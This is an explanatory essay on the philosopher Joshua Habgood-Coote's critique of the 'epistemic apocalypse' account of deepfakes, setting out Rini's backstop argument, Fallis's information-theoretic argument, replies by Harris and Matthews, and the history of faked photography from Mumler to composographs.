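# Joshua Habgood-Coote's critique of the "epistemic apocalypse" account of deepfakes

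## Why did philosophers expect deepfakes to destroy the value of recordings as evidence?

Deepfakes are realistic videos, images or sound clips made or altered with deep learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program finds patterns in large sets of examples. In the best-known early form, a program built a model of one person's face from many recordings and laid it over someone else's face in an existing video. According to the philosopher Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the word comes from the username of a Reddit user who gave away software for making such videos. Most people first heard of deepfakes in December 2017, when the technology site Motherboard reported on their use in pornography. Journalists soon began asking what would happen to public life once anyone could fabricate a speech by a president.

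Some of the answers were very dark, and Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, set out to criticise them. Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, gave the name "epistemic apocalypse narrative" to a view he found in journalism, law, media studies and philosophy alike ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Three claims make up the view:

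1. Deepfakes will have terrible effects on the social practices through which people gain and share knowledge.
2. Deepfakes have no historical precedent.
3. The solutions to deepfakes are technological.

Habgood-Coote disputes all three, arguing that the first depends on a mistaken account of how people learn from recordings, the second ignores a long history of faked photographs, and the third treats a social problem as a technical one. He does not claim that deepfakes are harmless, but he thinks "are deepfakes bad?" is the wrong question.

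Habgood-Coote traces the narrative to popular articles, most of them from 2018. The New York Times ran a column that year on whether the technology would destroy democracy. In The Atlantic, Franklin Foer predicted that fabricated videos would make people suspicious of everything they watched, destroying faith in "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality". Habgood-Coote finds two gaps in Foer's prediction. Foer doesn't explain how the worry about deepfakes differs from the general worry that any source of belief might deceive us, which philosophers have discussed for centuries and have standard replies to. He also doesn't explain why video in particular should be the strongest tether. Rini answers both questions, which is why Habgood-Coote treats Rini's paper as the clearest statement of the threat.

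Habgood-Coote's own definition of a deepfake is unusually broad. He counts any video made with both a recording technology and a deep learning system, whether or not it deceives anyone or was meant to. By this definition, a photograph from a camera with deep-learning autofocus is a deepfake, which he admits is odd. But the narrower definition, which covers only synthetic media with a deceptive purpose, oddly excludes the most famous examples, such as the video in which Barack Obama appears to comment on his former opponents, because their makers intended no deception. The broad definition also separates how a recording was made from whether it is accurate, which matters for the rest of his argument.

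### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

Rini starts from testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because another person says so. People don't have time to check most of what they know, so they believe speakers by default. Rini thinks they are justified in doing so unless they have evidence against the claim or the speaker. Much of the justification comes from two norms, sincerity and competence. A person who tells others something implies that she believes it and is in a position to know it. Anyone who regularly passes on falsehoods breaks one norm or the other and gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Fear of that reputation gives even people without good will a reason to tell the truth.

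Recordings add to this reason. Sometimes they correct false testimony outright, a function Rini calls acute correction. Her main example is a tape from Richard Nixon's secret Oval Office recording system. For months in 1974, Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides publicly vouched for him. Then he handed over the tape, recorded in June 1972, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned. Recordings can also settle disagreements where nobody has lied. Witnesses to the assassination of John Kennedy in 1963 disagreed about what they had seen and heard, and investigators could check their accounts against Abraham Zapruder's film.

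Rini gives more weight to deterrence, or passive regulation. People who know that a camera or phone may have caught an event have a reason to describe it carefully, even if nobody produces the recording. In May 2017, after firing James Comey as director of the FBI, Donald Trump wrote that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. A month later Trump admitted he had none. Many observers, Rini says, took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's recording system and so had good reason to speak as though tapes existed. She limits the claim to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. She suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but gives no figures.

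Correction and deterrence together make recordings what Rini calls an epistemic backstop. Recordings can settle disputes between people's testimony only if they are not just more testimony. To explain how they differ, Rini draws on Kendall Walton's 1984 argument that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph literally sees the thing in it. Her example is Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese. On Walton's view, someone looking at the 1865 photograph of Looty sees the dog across time, much as one sees a distant object through a telescope, while someone looking at the 1861 oil painting sees only the painter's version of her.

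Rini relies on Dan Cavedon-Taylor's claim that photographs give perceptual knowledge while paintings give only testimonial knowledge. This is weaker than the claim that a photograph lets us literally see a dog that died long ago, which many philosophers are reluctant to accept. Someone who learns from a painting trusts the painter's skill and honesty, just as a listener trusts a speaker's competence and sincerity. Rini was once puzzled by a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph settled the matter at once by showing her that the painter had rearranged the view.

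Cavedon-Taylor's later survey of the literature, *Deepfakes*, supports the contrast between photographs and testimony with an argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. If we learn that a photographer never meant to present a picture as a true record of what happened in a park, the picture is still as good a document as before, because its value depends on what the camera registered. A speaker's words, however, give us a reason to believe something only because the speaker chose to assert it. Rini extends this account from photographs to sound and video, which leads to her answer to the question Foer left open. She argues that video matters more than other sources because it gives people something close to seeing for themselves, and much of their trust in one another's word rests on that.

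### Backstop crises

When Rini wrote, deepfakes were not yet convincing. The security firm Deeptrace had counted about 15,000 of them online in summer 2019, and 96% were pornographic. Rini was concerned with the next five or ten years, and described her essay as an attempt to warn people before the harm began.

The harm would start with events Rini calls backstop crises. Suppose that late in an election campaign, a recording appears in which a candidate seems to conspire with foreign agents, and the candidate replies that someone fabricated it. Experts argue for weeks over blinks and lip movements, and the public divides along party lines. Rini says she would have serious doubts about such a recording even if she already suspected the candidate, since many people would have a motive to forge it. Whichever side wins, everyone has seen that it can be reasonable to challenge seemingly conclusive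 evidence, and they will wonder about the next recording too.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named the advantage that such a candidate enjoys the "liar's dividend". As the public learns that convincing fakes are possible, people can escape responsibility for what they did by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. This can work even if no deepfake exists, as long as the public knows about the technology. A case from Gabon in late 2018 comes close to this. President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke and been out of sight for months, appeared in a video that some opponents called a deepfake. According to Rini, the video now seems unlikely to have been one, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

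As crises accumulate, Rini expects viewers to start treating recordings like paintings, trusting them only as far as the reputation of whoever made them allows. A video would then be a form of testimony and could no longer serve as an independent check on it. Recordings would also lose their deterrent effect on witnesses, though more slowly. Witnesses who can always dismiss a recording as a deepfake have less reason to be careful, and listeners who understand this have less reason to believe strangers. Rini thinks the gravest danger is that viewers will learn to distrust all videos, so that deepfakes do damage even if they fool nobody. She is less afraid that viewers will believe fabricated videos, which is the danger most people think of first.

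Rini thinks it was reasonable to trust recordings, even though skilled fakers could always deceive people. But she argues that giving up this trust would do harm even if it was a mistake. Nobody alive in the developed world remembers how people judged testimony before recordings existed, and she doubts that nineteenth-century habits would work in an age of instant global communication. Some groups would also lose more than others. Smartphone videos of police violence against Black people in the United States have convinced audiences who did not believe the victims' own accounts.

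The argument depends heavily on the idea that only a source independent of testimony can keep testimony honest. Habgood-Coote questions this in a footnote, suggesting that people may have long checked different witnesses and reports against one another without relying on any single kind of source as a foundation. If so, video could become another form of testimony without disaster. Rini concedes that her account of the consequences is speculative and somewhat vague. She predicts that people will stop treating recordings as something like perception and will then become less truthful, but the first could happen without the second.

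### How much information a video carries

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gave a similar warning for a different reason. *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), an Axios article on his work and Rini's, reported that people generally trust video partly because it has been expensive and slow to fake. Fallis argued that videos will carry less information once faking becomes cheap. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he made this claim precise using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information.

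On that account, a signal R carries the information that S if R is more likely when S is true than when S is false:

P(R | S) > P(R | not S)

For example, S might be that a politician made a certain remark, and R that a video appears to show him making it. The more the first probability exceeds the second, the more information the signal carries and the better it is as evidence. Deepfakes raise the second probability because they produce videos of remarks that nobody made.

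Fallis compares this with mimicry among snakes. The venomous coral snake has bright stripes that warn predators away, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same pattern. As Keith Raymond Harris (2022) explains the comparison in *Real Fakes*, the stripes carry less information about venom wherever the harmless species also lives. The coral snakes need not have changed. Similarly, other people's fake videos make a genuine video weaker evidence, even if an honest person shot it with a good camera.

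An example with invented figures shows how much more common fakes could weaken video evidence. Suppose that 10% of rumours that a politician made an offensive remark are true, and that a genuine video appears for 40% of the true rumours and a convincing fake for 0.1% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 rumours, 1,000 are true and 400 of these come with a genuine video, while the 9,000 false ones produce nine fakes. A viewer who sees a video can then be about 98% sure that the politician made the remark (400 out of 409). If fakes instead appear for 10% of the false rumours, there are 900 fakes alongside the 400 genuine videos, and the viewer's confidence should fall to about 31% (400 out of 1,300).

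In information theory, the unit for this gain is the bit, and each bit is one doubling of the probability that the remark was real. The table extends the invented example to two more rates of faking.

| Share of false rumours with a convincing fake | Probability of the remark once a video appears | Information carried by the video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 82% | 3.0 bits |
| 10% | 31% | 1.6 bits |
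| 40% | 10% | 0 bits |

In the last row, a video is equally likely whether the rumour is true or false, so seeing one gives the viewer no information about the rumour. The amount of information also depends on the viewer. Someone who recognises nine out of ten fakes, and never mistakes a genuine video for a fake, faces a false-positive rate of 1% when everyone else faces 10%.

Fallis connects the loss of information to knowledge, which on the usual account requires justified true belief. Fakes can give viewers false beliefs or stop them from believing a genuine video, and those who still believe it may have less justification than before. How bad this becomes depends on how common undetected fakes are, which cannot be worked out from the formula alone. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny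 that the threat is serious. They think the cost of making a good fake, the punishment of people caught faking, and makers' and viewers' shared interest in accurate pictures will keep the proportion of fakes low.

### A change of kind or a change of amount

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, named Rini's and Fallis's arguments as the two main ones in a still very small philosophical literature, and thought Rini's the more substantial. Habgood-Coote also separates them, because Rini predicts a change in the kind of knowledge that video gives, while Fallis predicts only a change in the amount. This distinction shapes the rest of his paper. On Rini's account, a viewer who knows about deepfakes can no longer simply see what happened, and must either trust whoever made the video, as one trusts a witness, or reason from background beliefs about how likely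 a fake is. Even sorting reliable sources from unreliable ones, as Harris suggests, would mean accepting this change. Fallis expects video to remain the same sort of evidence but become weaker. Habgood-Coote concludes that Fallis's argument gives little support to the idea that people are losing touch with a common reality.

That conclusion is a little hasty. In the invented example, a change in amount takes a viewer from near certainty to thinking that the remark probably never happened, and a society would have good reason to worry if most videos lost that much value. Testing the two predictions also requires different evidence. Fallis's depends on how often viewers meet fakes they cannot recognise, while Rini's could come true while fakes were still rare, if enough public disputes persuaded people that any recording might be fake. But Habgood-Coote is right that only Rini describes the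 loss of something that video alone provided. He therefore directs his first argument at her premise that learning from a recording was ever like seeing for oneself. He thinks viewers have always relied on a social practice and its norms.

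## What does a viewer rely on when learning from a video?

On Rini's account, watching a video comes close to seeing the event oneself, and deepfakes will force viewers to take somebody's word for it instead. Habgood-Coote traces this dichotomy to an old contrast between photographs and drawings. Someone who draws a street can add a tree that was never there, while a photographer can add one only by changing the street. A photograph may also show something the photographer missed, such as a stranger pulling a face in the background, and a viewer who learns about the stranger is not relying on the photographer's beliefs. These differences suggest that drawings give interpersonal knowledge, which relies on one other person, and that photographs give personal knowledge, which relies only on oneself, as seeing and remembering do.

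Habgood-Coote accepts that photographs and drawings differ in these ways, but thinks we don't have to choose between personal and interpersonal knowledge. People often learn things by relying on a group. Suppose a woman hears a rumour that the prime minister resigned yesterday and dismisses it because she would have heard by now. She hasn't seen for herself that the prime minister is still in office, and nobody has told her so. She is relying on newspapers, broadcasters and talkative colleagues to have passed on the news if it were true. Habgood-Coote follows the philosopher Sandy Goldberg in calling this diffuse reliance, which means relying on a social practice and its norms to work properly, not on any one person.

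### Photographs, thermometers and the people behind them

The philosopher Dominic Lopes had already explained trust in photographs along these lines. In a passage from *Four Arts of Photography* (2016) that Habgood-Coote quotes, Lopes observes that digital technology has brought "no catastrophe", despite the worry about it. His explanation is that where people use photographs as evidence, manipulating them is unprofessional and brings punishment. Technical difficulty can't be the reason, because digital photographs are easy to manipulate. The use of film can't be the reason either, because newsrooms and forensic laboratories have largely abandoned it.

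This explanation also makes drawings and photographs look more alike. Habgood-Coote points out that drawings can come from well-regulated practices too, as when archaeologists draw artefacts and ornithologists draw bird species. The artist whose painting of a Greek temple misled Rini was free to rearrange the view. An archaeologist's drawing of the same temple might have served her as well as the photograph did.

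Lopes's explanation fits newspapers and courts better than it fits social media. Passers-by, who have no professional reputation to lose, shoot many of the smartphone videos that matter most to Rini, including those of police violence.

Goldberg's work on instruments covers amateurs more easily. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020), Goldberg argued that relying on an instrument can be a way of depending on other people, though it differs from relying on a speaker. People design instruments to track features of the world, and an instrument's reliability depends on how they design, operate and maintain it. A thermometer still seems very unlike a witness, because only a witness can deserve blame for getting something wrong or some credit for getting it right. In an earlier paper, Goldberg had leaned towards treating knowledge from instruments as personal.

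A parent who takes a child's temperature relies on the factory that calibrated the thermometer. On the view Habgood-Coote describes, the parent's belief about the temperature is justified if the people responsible for the thermometer follow appropriate norms. If the factory skipped the calibration and the reading happens to be right, the belief is true but unjustified. The parent is entitled to hold the thermometer's makers, though not the thermometer itself, accountable to the norms of their trade.

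Habgood-Coote treats recordings as a special case of this. Someone who learns from a video relies on the practices of operating cameras, processing recordings and distributing them to viewers. This explains why a viewer can learn about the stranger in the background even if the photographer never noticed him, as long as nobody pasted him in. It also explains why a photograph can keep its value as a document whatever the photographer meant by it, provided the camera worked and nobody tampered with the result.

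On this view, a deceptive deepfake is a breach of norms. Habgood-Coote leaves open which norms should govern filming, editing and presenting videos, but assumes that nobody should pass off an inaccurate deepfake as a real video. People already break the norms by cutting footage misleadingly, presenting old clips out of context, or changing the speed of a video, yet viewers still learn from videos. Deepfakes add to these breaches, and so lower the standing of beliefs based on video by degree. In a 2023 post on a Cardiff University blog, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, Habgood-Coote describes deepfakes as evidence of "less than perfect compliance" with the norms.

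The argument doesn't quite show that videos never gave people perceptual knowledge. Someone who wears glasses relies on an optician and a lens factory but still sees, and Rini could say the same of a viewer who relies on a camera. But the comparison also helps Habgood-Coote. If a few opticians began selling faulty lenses, people who wear glasses would have reason to trust their eyes a little less, but nobody would say that they had stopped seeing and begun taking the optician's word. Likewise, viewers who discover that they depend on other people have learned something about how they always knew things from video, and their knowledge need not have changed in kind.

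A larger gap concerns how much people can breach a practice's norms before it stops justifying beliefs. According to Habgood-Coote, Goldberg does not account for beliefs based on practices whose norms people only partly follow. Habgood-Coote suggests that such beliefs can still have some important justification if the breaches are "non-catastrophic", but he gives no test for when breaches become catastrophic. Instead, he argues from history that anyone who thinks deepfakes are catastrophic would also have to reject most of what people learned from photographs in the past.

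### Checking witnesses against one another

Even if video did become a form of testimony, one of Habgood-Coote's footnotes suggests that different sources of testimony could check one another. The sources would have to be independent of one another, but they could all be testimony.

Suppose, for example, that an event is as likely as not to have happened, and that each witness is right 80% of the time. If one witness says it happened, a listener can be 80% sure. If a second agrees, the figure rises to 94%, and with a third it reaches about 98%. Without any recording, the listener can then be as confident as someone who watched the video in the invented example of the politician's remark, when fakes were rare.

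The calculation assumes that the witnesses make their mistakes independently. A second witness who only repeats what the first one said adds no evidence. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, raises a similar difficulty for videos, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. The pictures on the screens may agree with one another, but he can't find out whether they match anything outside. News viewers can check some videos by other means, but not consistently, and someone could use AI to mass-produce matching videos of an event that never happened. Five matching clips may then be no better evidence than one. So to check sources against one another, people need some idea of where each one came from.

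### Harris's answer: who is showing the video?

Harris's *Video on demand* (2021), published two years before Habgood-Coote's paper, centres its reply to the pessimists on the claim that a video's force as evidence comes partly from its source. An audience may reject a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source it trusts. Harris expects this to remain true however many deepfakes people make. In a later essay, he compares trusted sources to God in Descartes's philosophy. Descartes trusted his senses because he thought a perfect God would not let them deceive him systematically. Nothing in a video can guarantee its accuracy, but a reputable news organisation that vouches for it can give viewers a similar reason to trust it.

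The invented example shows how much difference a source can make. When convincing fakes appeared for 10% of the false rumours, there were 900 fakes alongside the 400 genuine videos, so a viewer could be only about 31% sure that the politician had made the remark. Suppose a broadcaster checks every video, shows all the genuine ones and lets through one fake in a hundred. Its viewers see 400 genuine videos and nine fakes, which brings the false-positive rate back to 0.1%, and they can again be about 98% sure. People who see all 1,300 videos on anonymous accounts can still be only about 31% sure.

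Even imperfect checking helps a good deal. If a broadcaster let through one fake in ten, its viewers could still be about 82% confident in what they saw. But too much caution would deprive them of genuine videos. If the careful broadcaster also rejected half of the genuine videos, its viewers could still be about 96% sure of what they saw, but they would miss the 200 genuine videos it rejected. In *Real Fakes*, Harris likewise argues that viewers who restrict themselves to a few trusted channels miss chances to learn true things.

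Trusted channels can also fail. In July 2020, hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users to promote a bitcoin scam. *Video on demand* replies that getting a fake onto a trusted channel is still harder than making one, and that better security can make it harder yet. Harris is more worried about people who trust the wrong sources. Some people disbelieved the broadcast of the 1969 Moon landing, even though widely trusted broadcasters carried it. People who trust a bad source may also miss obvious signs that a video has been tampered with.

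Habgood-Coote agrees with Harris that predictions of disaster are exaggerated, but thinks Harris's solution concedes too much. In another footnote, he says that from Rini's point of view, anyone who responds to deepfakes by ranking sources by reliability is "effectively conceding" that deepfakes have changed what kind of knowledge video gives. This is the change Rini feared, even if viewers cope with it well.

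Harris's own notes give some support to this reading. *Video on demand* grants that video has arguably been a source of perceptual knowledge, and that it will arguably become less able to provide it as deepfakes spread. Harris adds that some videos may still provide testimonial knowledge, or another kind that depends on trusting the source. But in the later essay, he calls it an oversimplification to say that video once gave perceptual knowledge and now gives only something like testimony. People could always speed up a clip, film a lookalike or lie about where a scene took place, so viewers always had to consider the source. If that is right, deepfakes have not changed the kind of knowledge involved, and the charge of concession applies mainly to the earlier paper.

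Harris's and Habgood-Coote's positions are closer than the footnote suggests. Harris needs to explain why a broadcaster deserves trust, and a natural explanation is that its staff follow norms about checking footage and lose their jobs if they break them. Habgood-Coote needs a way to distinguish the many practices that produce videos, because newsrooms and anonymous accounts follow different norms. A viewer who gave all videos the same average level of trust would trust the newsroom too little and the anonymous account too much. If she knows a video's source, she can tell which practice she is relying on.

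### Could a small loss still destroy knowledge?

Habgood-Coote's argument is reassuring only if a loss of degree is easier to bear than a change of kind. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, gives a reason to doubt that it is. Matthews starts from a well-known philosophical puzzle in which Henry is driving through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. He happens to look at the one real barn and says, "There's a barn." He is right, and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake.

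Matthews constructs a digital version of Henry's case. A radiologist called Derek examines a patient's lung scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. He doesn't know that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. Matthews based the case on a real experiment in which radiologists failed to spot faked tumours 90% of the time. After the researchers warned them about the fakes, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans. Matthews thinks that Derek, like Henry, lacks knowledge even though his belief is true and he has used his abilities well.

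Suppose instead that the hacker altered only one scan in the batch. On the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's theory, knowledge requires a true belief that owes much to the person's abilities and that could not easily have been false. Whether something could easily have happened depends on how little would have had to change, not on how probable it was. A lottery win, for example, is very improbable, but only a few balls would have to fall differently. Very little would have had to change for Derek to pick up the altered scan, so he still lacks knowledge. Matthews argues that people who watch videos online are in much the same position, since most of what they see is genuine but a sophisticated fake might be among it. If so, Pritchard's theory implies that a tiny loss of reliability is enough to prevent them from gaining any knowledge from online videos.

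Matthews presents this as a problem for Pritchard, who would have to explain how people can depend so heavily on videos that give them no knowledge. The philosopher John Greco's theory avoids this result because it requires only that a person's way of forming beliefs is almost always right in the relevant surroundings. Derek then has knowledge when only one scan is fake, but not when nearly all of them are. This suits Habgood-Coote, who also wants to say that a few breaches of the norms don't undermine people's beliefs. He could add that deepfakes pose no special problem even under Pritchard's stricter standard, because if one convincing fake is enough to destroy knowledge, older kinds of fakery would have done so long ago.

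Habgood-Coote can answer Matthews as long as convincing fakes are rare. If they became common, viewers would lack knowledge on Greco's theory too, and it would matter little that the decline had been gradual. Attention to sources would not always help either. Derek's scans, for example, came from his own hospital, a very trustworthy source. Matthews also answers the appeal to sources by arguing that people can rely on trusted sites only while they can still trust online videos, which gets harder as fakes become more difficult to recognise. The radiologists had only the image to go on, so their poor results don't show how well a news organisation would do if it could also phone the person who shot the video.

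The loss would also vary between videos. In *Real Fakes*, Harris argues that knowledge is at risk where convincing fakes are likely to exist, even if nobody has made one yet. He imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, released just as the politician's opponents were about to fabricate one. A viewer who believes the genuine video is right but could easily have been fooled. Few people have a reason to fake a video of the same politician saying a platitude, so a video of that remains good evidence. This is awkward for Habgood-Coote, because the videos that people have most reason to fake, such as recordings of scandals, are often the ones that Rini wants as a backstop, and the loss among them might be large even if the average loss is small.

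### Trusting the machine

In Cavedon-Taylor's summary, the philosopher Oliver Laas argues that someone who presses a button without a second thought trusts the machine itself rather than its makers. His evidence is that people feel a particular anger or disappointment towards machines that fail them. People trust recording technology in this way and believe by default what recordings show. Laas thinks deepfakes do harm because they will end this trust.

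Habgood-Coote can accept most of this, because Laas describes what people trust, while the theory of diffuse reliance concerns what makes their beliefs justified. The parent with the thermometer may never have thought about the factory, but the belief about the child's temperature still depends on the factory's work. Laas's own remedy is a shared, tamper-proof record of each recording's history, kept on a blockchain, so that viewers can check whether anyone has interfered with the recording. Viewers would also rely on the people who design and run that system.

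Laas may still be right that viewers will lose the habit of believing recordings, even if most of the people who make and share them behave well. The theory of diffuse reliance doesn't rule this out, because it is about when viewers are entitled to believe a video, not whether they will.

### Deterrence after a loss of degree

Rini's claim that recordings deter people from lying is the hardest for Habgood-Coote to answer. Suppose the politician in the invented example is deciding whether to deny the remark, and will lose office if a video appears and most voters believe it. While fakes are rare, voters will believe the video, and a denial would be foolish. Once fakes accompany 10% of false rumours, voters can be only 31% sure, and the politician can lie and keep the job. The video loses value gradually, but the politician's reason to tell the truth disappears once most voters would no longer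 believe the video. Voters who already like the politician will probably stop believing it sooner.

Habgood-Coote could reply that recordings were never the only deterrent to lying. If sources of testimony check one another, a liar also has to worry about colleagues who were in the room and documents someone may have kept. This is plausible for many everyday lies, but it fits Rini's main example less well, because Nixon's closest defenders stood by him for months and turned on him only when they had the tape. Habgood-Coote's footnote is too brief to establish how well the other checks would deter lying without recordings.

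His account of norms doesn't fill the gap either, because the norms he describes apply to people who make, edit and share recordings. A politician who dismisses a genuine video as a deepfake has done none of these things. The politician has broken only the ordinary norm against lying, and Rini thinks people follow that norm partly because they fear recordings.

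## Are deepfakes a new technical problem or an old social one?

Habgood-Coote uses the history of photography to show that recordings can remain useful as evidence despite a lot of faking. People have altered photographs since the 1840s, and viewers have still learned from photographs. Much of his evidence comes from Mia Fineman's *Faking It*, a history of manipulated photography before Photoshop. Early photographers could not capture the details of a landscape without overexposing the sky, so many combined two negatives, and some used the same clouds in several pictures. Portrait studios hired artists to make clients look more attractive in their portraits. These techniques could work without deceiving anyone, but other photographers did intend to deceive viewers.

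### Spirits, communards and composographs

In the 1860s, the American photographer William Mumler sold portraits in which a pale figure, supposedly a dead relative, appeared behind the sitter. He made them with multiple exposures. In 1869 he faced a hearing on charges of larceny and fraud, and several experts testified against him. *I believe in faking*, by the historian Andie Tucher (2017), reports that many sitters trusted their feelings over the experts. John J. Glover of Quincy, Massachusetts, insisted that the faint old lady behind him was his mother.

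A column in the New York World that May raised worries much like those about deepfakes in 2018. "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" the writer asked. He or she imagined a picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace, and feared for private reputations and the work of future historians.

Two years later, the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced *Les Crimes de la Commune*, a series about the revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. It showed communards imprisoning women and priests and shooting captives. Appert photographed the real streets after the Commune had fallen, posed actors separately, and replaced their heads with those of communards. He then pasted the figures into the scene and painted over the joins. The caption on one massacre picture gives a street number, a date and a time. The pictures sold widely as prints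 and postcards. Nobody knows how many buyers believed them, though Habgood-Coote thinks a public unfamiliar with photographic tricks would have taken them seriously. In the 1930s, a historian mistook them for real photographs of staged events, which gives some support to the World's worry about historians.

The New York Evening Graphic, a tabloid nicknamed the "porno-graphic", illustrated the news with staged and composite pictures that it called composographs. One from January 1927 illustrated the marital scandal of "Daddy" Browning and his wife, Peaches. Many others were sexualised pictures of women. Habgood-Coote sees the composographs as forerunners of deepfake pornography, and Appert's head swaps as forerunners of political face swaps. Film footage of the Spanish-American War of 1898 also included fakes, such as staged cavalry charges and naval battles fought with toy boats.

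Photographs could also mislead when nobody had faked them. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film and its processing for white skin, using reference cards that showed pale women. Photographs of people with darker skin distorted their skin tone and often obscured their faces in shadow. Habgood-Coote counts this as another failure of the norms for designing and operating cameras, one that harmed some groups more than others.

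### How "fake" became an insult

In the mid-1880s, American reporters borrowed the word "fake" from the theatre and the underworld and used it cheerfully. According to Tucher, a fake was usually a modest embellishment, such as changing a "washed-out blonde" of 23 into a charming brunette of 16 in a story about a professor's indiscretion. An 1894 handbook advised young journalists to be truthful in essentials and imaginative in the rest. By the end of the 1890s, reporters who thought of themselves as professionals had disowned the practice. Joseph Pulitzer's World hung signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

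Some photographers adopted the word "faking" just as reporters were giving it up. In 1902, a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America, "I believe in faking", and the audience reportedly responded with enthusiasm. Newspaper photographers eventually rejected faking. In Habgood-Coote's summary of Tucher's research, they won the public's trust by stressing that a camera is a machine and by openly committing to the truth. They also used "faker" as an insult for colleagues who manipulated pictures. The Graphic went on printing composographs into the 1930s, but by then documentary photographers thought such pictures broke their norms.

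Habgood-Coote concludes that changes in social practice did as much as changes in technology to deal with faked photographs. But people became alarmed again when the technology changed. In 1985, Whole Earth Review put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything".

### Does the past set a limit on the damage?

Habgood-Coote uses this history to pose a dilemma for anyone who calls deepfakes a catastrophic breach of norms. If breaches on that scale make recordings worthless as evidence, then earlier fakery had already made them worthless, and people have learned almost nothing from photographs. But if people did learn from photographs despite the fakery, they can also learn from videos despite deepfakes.

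A pessimist can reply that the share of fakes matters. In the earlier invented example, a video was still good evidence when convincing fakes accompanied 1% of false rumours, but worthless when they accompanied 40%. Appert's montages show that photography remained useful as evidence despite some deception, but it could still fail under much more.

Habgood-Coote would answer that photo manipulation was sometimes the norm. He quotes the editor of a photography magazine who wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". But on Tucher's account, most of what people then called faking was retouching or embellishment, so the remark is poor evidence that most photographs deceived anyone about what had happened. Tucher also notes that photographs were almost absent from mass-circulation newspapers in the 1880s and 1890s. Readers then got their news from text and engravings, so faked photographs threatened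 them less than faked video threatens people who now get their news from video.

It may also be right to distrust some old photographs. A historian who knows how Appert worked should doubt any dramatic picture of the Commune's crimes unless other evidence supports it, but can still trust a photograph of a Paris street. Habgood-Coote himself says manipulation may have been widespread only in certain periods and genres. A pessimist could therefore accept that composographs were worthless as evidence, and predict the same for videos of political scandals, without doubting recordings in general.

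The history refutes the claim that deepfakes have no precedent. It also shows that a practice can recover from widespread faking, although the recovery Tucher describes took decades and depended on employed photographers with reputations to protect.

### Rini's four reasons why video differs

Rini anticipated the objection from history. She discusses Arthur Conan Doyle, who in 1920 vouched for two girls' photographs of fairies that were really cardboard drawings, and Stalin's retouchers, who removed three comrades from a 1926 group portrait until he stood alone. Habgood-Coote complains that writers who mention such cases treat them as isolated exceptions. This is a little unfair to Rini, who calls the fairies the start of a "century-long trend", although the trend began half a century earlier. She asks why trust in recordings survived that trend, and Photoshop after it, and gives four reasons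 to think that deepfakes could undermine that trust even though older fakes didn't.

One is psychological. Video unfolds in time, as ordinary experience does, and people find it more gripping than still pictures, so losing faith in it may disturb them more. The toy boat films of 1898 suggest that faked video can still grip people, but few people then had spent their lives relying on film.

Rini's next reason is that deepfakes can be made to order. In 2016, a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked them so quickly. Once people can fake a matching pair overnight, someone in Lewandowski's position can dismiss both as fakes.

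Machine learning also lets people mass-produce fake videos. Rini fears that propagandists will flood the public with conflicting videos of the same event, as they already do with written fake news. They succeed if people give up trying to work out which sources are reliable, even if nobody believes a particular video.

Her last reason is that video has helped people trust photographs. In late 2019, a photograph appeared to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a campaign rally, and a journalist looked for a video to find out what had happened. Photoshop may already have reduced photographs to something like testimony, without disaster, because people could check them against video, but there may be nothing comparable to check video against.

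This reason fits the history worst of the four. Documentary photographers won the public's trust long before there was video of most events to compare with their pictures, and professional norms explain their success better. The reasons about speed and quantity are much harder to answer from history. Appert needed actors, a studio and a lot of paint for each scene, and could not have produced a second view by the next morning to answer a sceptic. These reasons also bear directly on the dilemma, because cheap and fast production could raise the share of fakes far above anything in the past.

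### A new kind of medium?

Millière (2022) argues that deep learning has produced new kinds of audiovisual media, and that people who think of deepfakes as a better Photoshop misunderstand them. As Cavedon-Taylor explains the argument, a face-swapping program first reconstructs the whole image and then changes the face, even though the result looks like a local edit. Deep learning can also combine invented speech and moving pictures seamlessly, and lets a user control the result in real time.

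Millière's classification is compatible with most of what Habgood-Coote says, because it sorts media by how people make them, while Habgood-Coote's precedents concern what people use them for. An entirely new kind of picture can serve the same purpose as a postcard from 1871. Real-time control is the exception, since it permits uses with no close photographic precedent. Rini imagines an actor who wears a politician's face and voice in a live television interview and can answer questions, which the communards in Appert's pictures couldn't do.

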